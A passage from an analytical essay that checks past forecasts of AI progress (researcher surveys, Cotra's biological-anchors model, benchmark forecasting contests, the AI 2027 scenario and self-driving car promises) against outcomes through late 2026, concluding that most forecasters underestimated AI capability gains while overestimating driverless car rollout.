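| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | −30 |
| Simon and Newell: important theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 1996, on a generous reading | −29 |
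| Simon: any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Not by 2026 | At least −46 |
| Good: machines take over the hardest science | 1962 | 1978 | Not by 2026 | At least −48 |
| Minsky: few parts of intellect beyond machines | 1967 | About 1997 | Disputed | −29 or worse |
| McCarthy and Michie: program beats Levy | 1968 | 1978 | Late 1980s | About −10 |
| Hut: computer beats people at Go | 1997 | About 2097 | 2016 | About +81 |
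| Usual estimate for Go | 2014–15 | About 2024–25 | 2016 | About +8 or +9 |

Every forecast made before 1970 gave a date that was too early, and both forecasts about Go gave dates that were too late. This is partly because the early forecasters were building the machines and were excited by their first results, while Hut was an outsider who admired Go.

In both games, the errors shrank once forecasters had strong programs to study. In 1957 Simon and Newell had little evidence beyond a program that proved theorems in logic and a few that played basic chess. Chess programs then improved steadily for thirty years, and players could measure that progress by the opponents the programs beat. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) points to similarly regular trends in other games and in computer vision, and suggests that experts could use them to make forecasts. But a measured trend reflects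 the methods that produced it. AlphaGo arrived earlier than expected because it added neural networks to the kind of search that earlier Go programs had used, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier programs' results.

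## How well have surveys of AI researchers predicted what AI can do?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper that suggested forecasting AI from trends in games and computer vision, reported on a survey. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and when they would do everything better than people. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. The researchers made the earliest forecasts well before ChatGPT was released, and many of the dates they gave have now passed.

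### How the answers become a date

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues, which were two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and six venues in 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that invitations went to 18,459 working email addresses that year and 15 per cent of the recipients responded. The organisers offered each recipient $50, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about its dangers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

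Half of the respondents give the years by which they think an event will be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely to have happened. The other half give its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The survey's date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some event by 2040 at 90, 30 and 30 per cent. The average is 50, so the group's date is 2040, even though two of the three think the event will probably take longer. Both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

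AI researchers gave different dates for human-level AI depending on how they were asked, though both forms of the question should produce the same date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 those asked for years put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date gives both groups equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

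Another change of wording moves the date much further. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, but in all three surveys its forecast date was more than 60 years later.

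| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Sarma and colleagues treat this gap as an effect of framing. Grace and colleagues suspect the same but mention other differences. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not. Whatever the cause, the forecasts can't reflect a settled opinion, because the date moves by 69 years with the wording.

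### The thirteen-year drop

The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The most likely cause is the progress researchers had just seen, as OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The change in venues probably doesn't explain the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that it made no notable difference to opinions. The form of the question doesn't explain it either, because even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents gave a shorter time than the 2022 group as a whole.

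Yet the dates for the 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates couldn't have moved 13 years earlier. Still, researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about AI in general than about particular tasks.

*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* reports that the date has also moved later. When people from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined date for HLMI went from 2062 to 2076. The date has presumably moved closer again since 2023, because the full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 survey, ends with "sooner than we thought". These dates can't be scored until HLMI arrives, but forecasts for individual tasks can be scored sooner.

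### Grading the milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 tasks. He compared the year AI first managed each task with the year by which the 2016 respondents had given it a 50 per cent chance of doing so. By his count, they had expected six milestones too late and six too soon, and he concluded that they had got the pace of progress "just right". For example, they had correctly picked 2023 as the year AI would manage to write a high-school history essay. They had also been almost sure that AI would have beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not, and this was the only outcome outside their 90 per cent range.

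Alexander's figures suggest that the 2016 group was, if anything, slightly too optimistic, though his count makes its errors look more evenly split between early and late. In his list of 2016 forecasts, he marks AI as already able to reconstruct a scene from a video and to transcribe accented speech as well as a person, but in his list of 2022 forecasts he marks both as still to come. Without those two, only four milestones arrived sooner than the 2016 group expected. His table also shows eight that were late, three of them by a year or less.

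In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a grant-maker who studies AI forecasts, pointed out in Planned Obsolescence that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the 2016 group expected, and language and programming more quickly. The overall score looked good partly because these errors cancelled out.

The 2022 respondents did far worse, with nine milestones arriving sooner than they expected and none later. Alexander reports that the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving as early as they did. The table shows the errors for those nine, followed by two mathematical milestones that AI has met since. A plus sign means the milestone arrived sooner than the respondents expected.

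| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Met | 2016 error (years) | 2022 error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | 0 | +8 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 | −0.5 | +4 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | +5 | +4 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 | −1 | +5 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 | −1 | +4.5 |
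| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | +4 | +5 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | +4 | +10 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | +4 | +9 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | 0 | +2 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 | At least +25 | At least +1 |
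| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 | At least +40 | At least +11 |

The average error over the first nine rows is +1.6 years for the 2016 forecasts and +5.7 years for the 2022 forecasts. Both averages overstate the respondents' caution, because the table omits tasks that AI had not managed when Alexander graded the list. The dates forecast in 2016 had already passed for five of those tasks: providing phone banking, folding laundry, beating the best players of Angry Birds and of StarCraft, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

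Of the 32 dates forecast in 2016, 28 fall by the end of 2026. AI has surely reached some of the milestones that Alexander marked as unmet. For example, chatbots can now translate as well as a fluent amateur, which the 2016 group expected in 2023 and the 2022 group in 2027. But the year they first did so is debatable, so whether a forecast was a year or two early or late depends on who is judging.

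### How the same questions produced a good score and a bad one

Alexander's two grades are less comparable than they look, because he graded both surveys in 2023. The earliest date forecast in the 2022 survey was 2024, so none of its forecasts could yet have turned out too optimistic.

Three of the nine early milestones had also happened before the 2022 survey began. For example, the AI program Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but respondents predicted that milestone for 2027. They may have assumed that the survey asked only about milestones not yet reached. That wouldn't explain their errors on five other milestones, which they put between four and ten years away but ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed. These five errors weren't independent, though, because a single product met all five milestones.

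Alexander suspects that the respondents were expressing how hard a task seemed rather than estimating a date. A researcher who thought a task hard but not hopeless would give about the same number of years, such as six, whenever anyone asked. In 2016 that answer meant 2022, which turned out to be about right for tasks that ChatGPT could do, but in 2022 it meant 2028, which was far too late. The predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years between the two surveys. It should have moved six if the respondents were only repeating the same number of years, and not at all if they were forecasting a fixed event and had learned nothing new.

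The dates in Alexander's tables support him. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away, including those for folding laundry, assembling any Lego set, and the poker milestone that AI had already met. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median of round numbers is often round. But researchers with a clear idea of which tasks were nearly solved would surely have given more varied dates. The order in which the 2022 group expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

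The 2016 respondents may have been about right on average without knowing much about individual tasks. They expected moderate progress within about a decade, and that happened, though with more progress in language and less in robotics than they expected. By 2022, respondents who answered in the same way predicted that several tasks were years away when AI was months from doing them or could already do them.

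### Mathematics

The largest misses came in mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to take fifty years, until 2066, to prove theorems worthy of top journals. Those surveyed in 2023 still expected this to take 22 years. They expected solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to take 27 years, the longest of the 39 tasks on that year's list. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000.

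They gave a similar answer a year later. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median date by which respondents to the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve such a problem was about 2054. In September 2026 AI appears to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

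The 2024 forecast was about 28 years too late. Respondents expected a wait of roughly 30 years, and the actual wait was under two, even if only the Riemann proof counts. The error may be slightly larger by the surveys' definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Piet Hut's remark about Go had a larger error, but he was one astrophysicist, while the survey respondents were more than a thousand researchers who published at the main AI conferences and were forecasting their own technology.

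Many of the researchers surveyed apparently thought mathematics would be one of the last fields machines would master. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to wire a new house five years before they could prove a publishable theorem, which now looks like the wrong order. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often gave answers in the "computer and mathematical" group. Todd, who had given a low probability to a breakthrough by the end of 2027, explains that he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. Forecasting panels also underestimated progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few to predict it, in July 2025.

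Working closely with the technology did not make these researchers too hopeful, although it had made the field's founders so, and Tichy's Austrian results might suggest it would. But AI researchers aren't usually research mathematicians, so they were only partly specialists on this question.

### A model that was right about most things

Cotra's own 2020 forecast shows more clearly how a date can go wrong. It came from "biological anchors", a model she had built at Open Philanthropy that compares the computation needed to train an AI as capable as a person with the computation companies can afford. Nobody knew how much would be needed, so she averaged several guesses. Most were based on the human brain, but one used the computation done by all animal brains in the history of evolution. She then projected how much companies would spend, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how quickly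 better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The model predicted that companies would be able to afford enough computation in the 2050s, not far from the HLMI date in the 2022 survey.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026 on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's forecast with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the huge data centres of the following years. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she projected that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, a rate that, if steady, produces a trillionfold increase in less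 than 12 years instead of almost 22.

Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve came mainly from one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress than that because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability. Her argument was reasonable, but later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on ones that are already easy, and matching the 2012 program was easy by 2019. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

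Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late, but so far that judgment rests on newer forecasts. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, the date moved from 2043 to 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. That is a narrower ability than HLMI. The error in the algorithm figure is already established, and anyone could find it because Cotra had published each assumption separately. A survey date can't be checked this way, because nobody can see which belief produced it.

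Cotra's model was also too confident. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely. Two years after the report came out, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this overconfidence. He argued that the model should have used ranges instead of single values for important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

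## How well have forecasting contests predicted AI test scores?

AI Impacts offered its respondents the same payment whether or not their forecasts came true, whereas forecasting contests usually reward accuracy and ask about things that anyone can check within a few years. Contests about AI have mostly asked about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The forecasters have included AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in earlier contests, usually on world events. Most forecasters expected scores to rise more slowly than they did.

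### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from 60 to 70 people on the platform Hypermind. They predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was then 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but AI reached 50.3 per cent, about what they had predicted for 2025.

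They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from high-school to postgraduate level. AI scored 67.5 per cent instead of the expected 57.1. This result and the one for MATH both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. The forecasters came closer on a test of video recognition. They were slightly too optimistic on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image-recognition programs cope with pictures altered to fool them.

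The size of the miss on MATH depended heavily on timing. A language model called Minerva raised the record from about 7 per cent to 50.3 per cent on the day of the deadline, so the forecast would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier. Over the full four years, though, the forecasters were too cautious. They predicted 52 per cent for June 2025, but the best score was already 94.8 per cent at the start of that year, when a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021) closed.

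The average forecaster stood to win only about $20 per question, so some may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to a group with a good forecasting record and an interest in AI, and they gave the MATH score only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50 per cent by 2026.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He and the Metaculus crowd did best, and the Hypermind forecasters did worst. AI scored 69.6 per cent on MATH, slightly below Steinhardt's median, and 86.4 per cent on MMLU, somewhat above his median for that test. Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt had calculated beforehand that combining the strengths of two existing systems would give 74.2 per cent. He had also published the reasons for his forecasts, so readers could check whether he had been right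 by luck. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH did happen, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

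| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A low probability for a single score doesn't by itself show that a forecaster was biased. If the figures in the first three rows are the chances of AI scoring at least as high as it did, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50 per cent over many benchmarks. The experts averaged 30 per cent on these three and the superforecasters 12 per cent, so both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters much more so. The size of the gap between the groups is uncertain, because there are only three benchmarks and better language models raised all three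 scores together.

Steinhardt points out that in the first round the superforecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance to a MATH score above 55 per cent by 2024. Minerva reached 50 per cent at about the time they were answering. The experts may have learned of this result sooner, which could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

Forecasters in the same tournament also overestimated some technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

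The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This fits Tichy's finding in Austria that specialists are more optimistic about their own subjects. The experts' optimism may therefore explain their better result on AI as much as their knowledge does.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy.

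Yet the individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which assumed that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Even the median forecast did not beat the trend rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Their success is therefore a poor guide to how well they would predict benchmark scores. For example, the MATH record had barely moved before Minerva, and simply extending that trend would not have predicted 50 per cent.

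### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later survey came much closer. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far sooner than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had expected.

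| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
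| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it thought the score was 66.3 per cent, but the error is twice as large against the corrected score. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it because these would invite scrutiny.

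The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive because many respondents had already seen more than half of the year's rise. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record from 2 to 24 per cent, and the organisers added this result to the survey a few weeks after it opened. Other people who knew about the rise still guessed well above the outcome. A list of related questions on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) shows a median forecast of 64.7 per cent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025.

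The respondents were also forecasting only a year ahead, which is much easier than forecasting two or three years ahead, as in the 2022 tournament. Their belief in fast progress doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate.

Respondents did much worse on revenue, expecting about half of what the three companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 rather than December. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold, but many respondents expected it to double or triple, so even with the right starting figure they would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

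But they overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem to be more than three times what it turned out to be. Some had thought that job losses and safety worries would alarm people within the year.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel every month. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts for it, including leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy.

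When the first survey asked about FrontierMath, the best AI score was 19 per cent. The median expert forecast 75 per cent for the end of 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50 per cent. Todd, a panellist, reports that AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Of the experts, 23 per cent had expected a score of at least 90 per cent by 2030. Todd himself forecast 97 per cent for 2030 but only 32 per cent for the end of 2026, a score AI passed before the end of 2025.

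Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he was unsure whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. He thinks going from 2 to 4 per cent is as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a low score that is doubling steadily will soon gain many points at a time.

The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 achieved 33 per cent just after the survey closed. Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53 per cent. But a reader of the institute's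 post noted that the test then had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant five correct answers and 14 per cent about two. Models reached the score forecast for 2030 five years early, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how much they had improved.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of time horizons, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At 80 per cent success, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

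The panel also gave low odds to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem soon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts put the chance of AI solving one or substantially helping to solve one at 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The Navier–Stokes problem was solved about a year later.

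In their written reasons, panellists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore or dismiss such statements, and one quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who thought AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about the problems. Many also pointed out that nobody can collect the prize until at least two years after publication, which in their view nearly ruled out the early dates whatever AI could do. Some of the low forecasts may therefore have reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI.

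All these comparisons use forecasts whose deadlines have not yet passed, so they are biased towards finding underestimates, as was Alexander's early grading of the 2022 survey. The 2022 tournament and the survey for 2025 don't have this problem on the questions scored here, because those questions had reached their deadlines.

The panel's broader questions are harder to interpret. One described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panellists to predict which of the three the panel would choose in 2030. Critics objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had framed this question and reported the answers, and the institute revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

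### Who expected fast progress?

The best-known forecast of very rapid progress is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be, knowing that each added detail made the whole less likely. Its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

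In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, ten months of progress in the scenario would take about fifteen months in reality. They raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July, after more data came in. In August, they and their colleague Brendan Halstead gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

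The scenario therefore overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than many people would have guessed. Its writers graded their own predictions, and the figure depends on how they combine them. In February, averaging across categories gave between 58 and 66 per cent, while counting each prediction separately gave 75 or 84. In August they dropped the oldest predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. The scenario had expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by then, but it reached only 74.5. Dropping this prediction may explain part of the improvement.

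Like the AI Digest respondents, the writers overestimated public concern, which they call their biggest error, and underestimated revenue. They expected the largest AI company to have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at about $65 billion. They also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but have seen no sign of this.

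Their own dates moved towards the scenario during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Such a speed-up had less than a 4 per cent chance under even their most aggressive model from less than three months earlier.

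They now give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. That forecast is still untested and rests on a rough estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

Ajeya Cotra had come third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The record was then about five hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. She now guessed more than 100 hours.

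That result did not prove the January forecast wrong. Twelve hours was half of Cotra's median of 24, and METR's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because its tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. But 24 hours now seemed too low to her because progress could continue at the same pace for ten more months.

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 have held up better than she suggests. In January she gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks them as of 13 August. AI had probably done three of the easier tasks, including finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and arguably one of the harder ones, writing a paper fit for a leading mathematics journal.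 Her probabilities imply that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, so they look about right, although she judges that AI is reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she predicted.

### Experts, superforecasters and company heads

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most. He thought AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

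The 2022 tournament supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters, but the newer panel gives less reason for it, perhaps because superforecasters have learned from their earlier mistakes. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success in 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual effect on society about twice as much as experts had, while the public's estimate had barely changed.

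Todd's verdict on company heads is rather generous. He suggests that anyone who expected a six-month promise to take between six and 18 months would have done well, but 18 months is three times as long as promised. The statement about the Millennium problem fits his rule, since the solution came about 20 months after a promise of 12 to 18, though from OpenAI rather than DeepMind. Other statements are too vague to score. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Murphy and colleagues quote this remark but don't say how anyone would measure it.

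### Are test scores a fair measure of progress?

Contest organisers need questions with clear answers, so they choose tasks that are easy to specify and mark. Planned Obsolescence concedes that such tasks are also easier for AI. Companies can train a model on them by letting it try repeatedly and rewarding correct answers. Companies also have a commercial reason to do well on famous tests. Anthropic often puts its SWE-bench Verified score first when it announces a model, and according to Epoch AI, some people's job is to raise such scores. Fast progress on benchmarks could therefore make progress elsewhere look faster than it is.

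Cotra's list gives some support to this objection. In August 2026 AI was still clearly unable to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she found no documented case of it planning a child's birthday party from start to finish. Both jobs require an agent to deal reliably with many people over several weeks, though neither requires rare knowledge. Even RE-Bench, which is meant to resemble AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback. Epoch AI warns that a high score on it doesn't mean AI could do a researcher's job.

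Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that some of the questions have appeared in the models' training data. A model trained on the answers can score well without being more capable. Forecasters who ignored this would underestimate the scores even if they were right about the models' abilities.

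These objections limit what the contests can show, but they don't explain away the underestimates. Forecasters also badly underestimated revenue, which isn't a benchmark. By Todd's account, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue to reach a combined annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters were also far too cautious about unsolved problems in mathematics, where no company could have trained its models on the answers.

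## Has AI entered work and daily life as fast as forecast?

At the end of 2025 the leading AI companies were earning about twice what forecasters had expected, so customers had taken up some kinds of AI faster than forecast. Driverless cars have spread more slowly than forecast. Executives promised them for years before passengers could order one, and the cars are still rare.

### Driverless cars

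The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018. By Brooks's count in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), none of the 18 had come true by the time he wrote.

That count depends on a strict reading of "self-driving car". In 2017 people generally took the term to mean a car that would go wherever they told it without further human help, and many expected to own one. Companies have delivered a narrower service, using taxis with no one in the driver's seat that operate in certain cities and can get advice from a remote worker. A more generous judge might count some of the 18 predictions as late successes.

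Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest such service in the United States. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week, and that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. That is impressive for a technology many people had written off, but the rides amount to about one a year for every 13 Americans.

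Growth has also slowed. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, to 15 million, and was giving over 400,000 a week by February 2026 (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). Nine months later the weekly figure was only about a quarter higher, partly because Waymo stopped using freeways from May until late July. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $372 million.

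The table compares some of the promises with the results.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executives: 18 predictions about self-driving cars | 2018–2025 | None met, on a strict reading |
| Waymo: open in Austin and Atlanta | End of 2025 | Opened in both |
| Tesla, in October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Target cut to about 60 in November |
| Tesla: robotaxis in six more cities | End of 2025 | In none of them |
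| Waymo: five more US cities, making ten | End of 2026 | In 15 by late October |
| Waymo, in February 2026: more than 20 further cities, some abroad | End of 2026 | About nine more in the US by late October |

Waymo kept its modest promises but will probably miss its ambitious goal of reaching 20 more cities, though it said only that new investment would "help" it do so.

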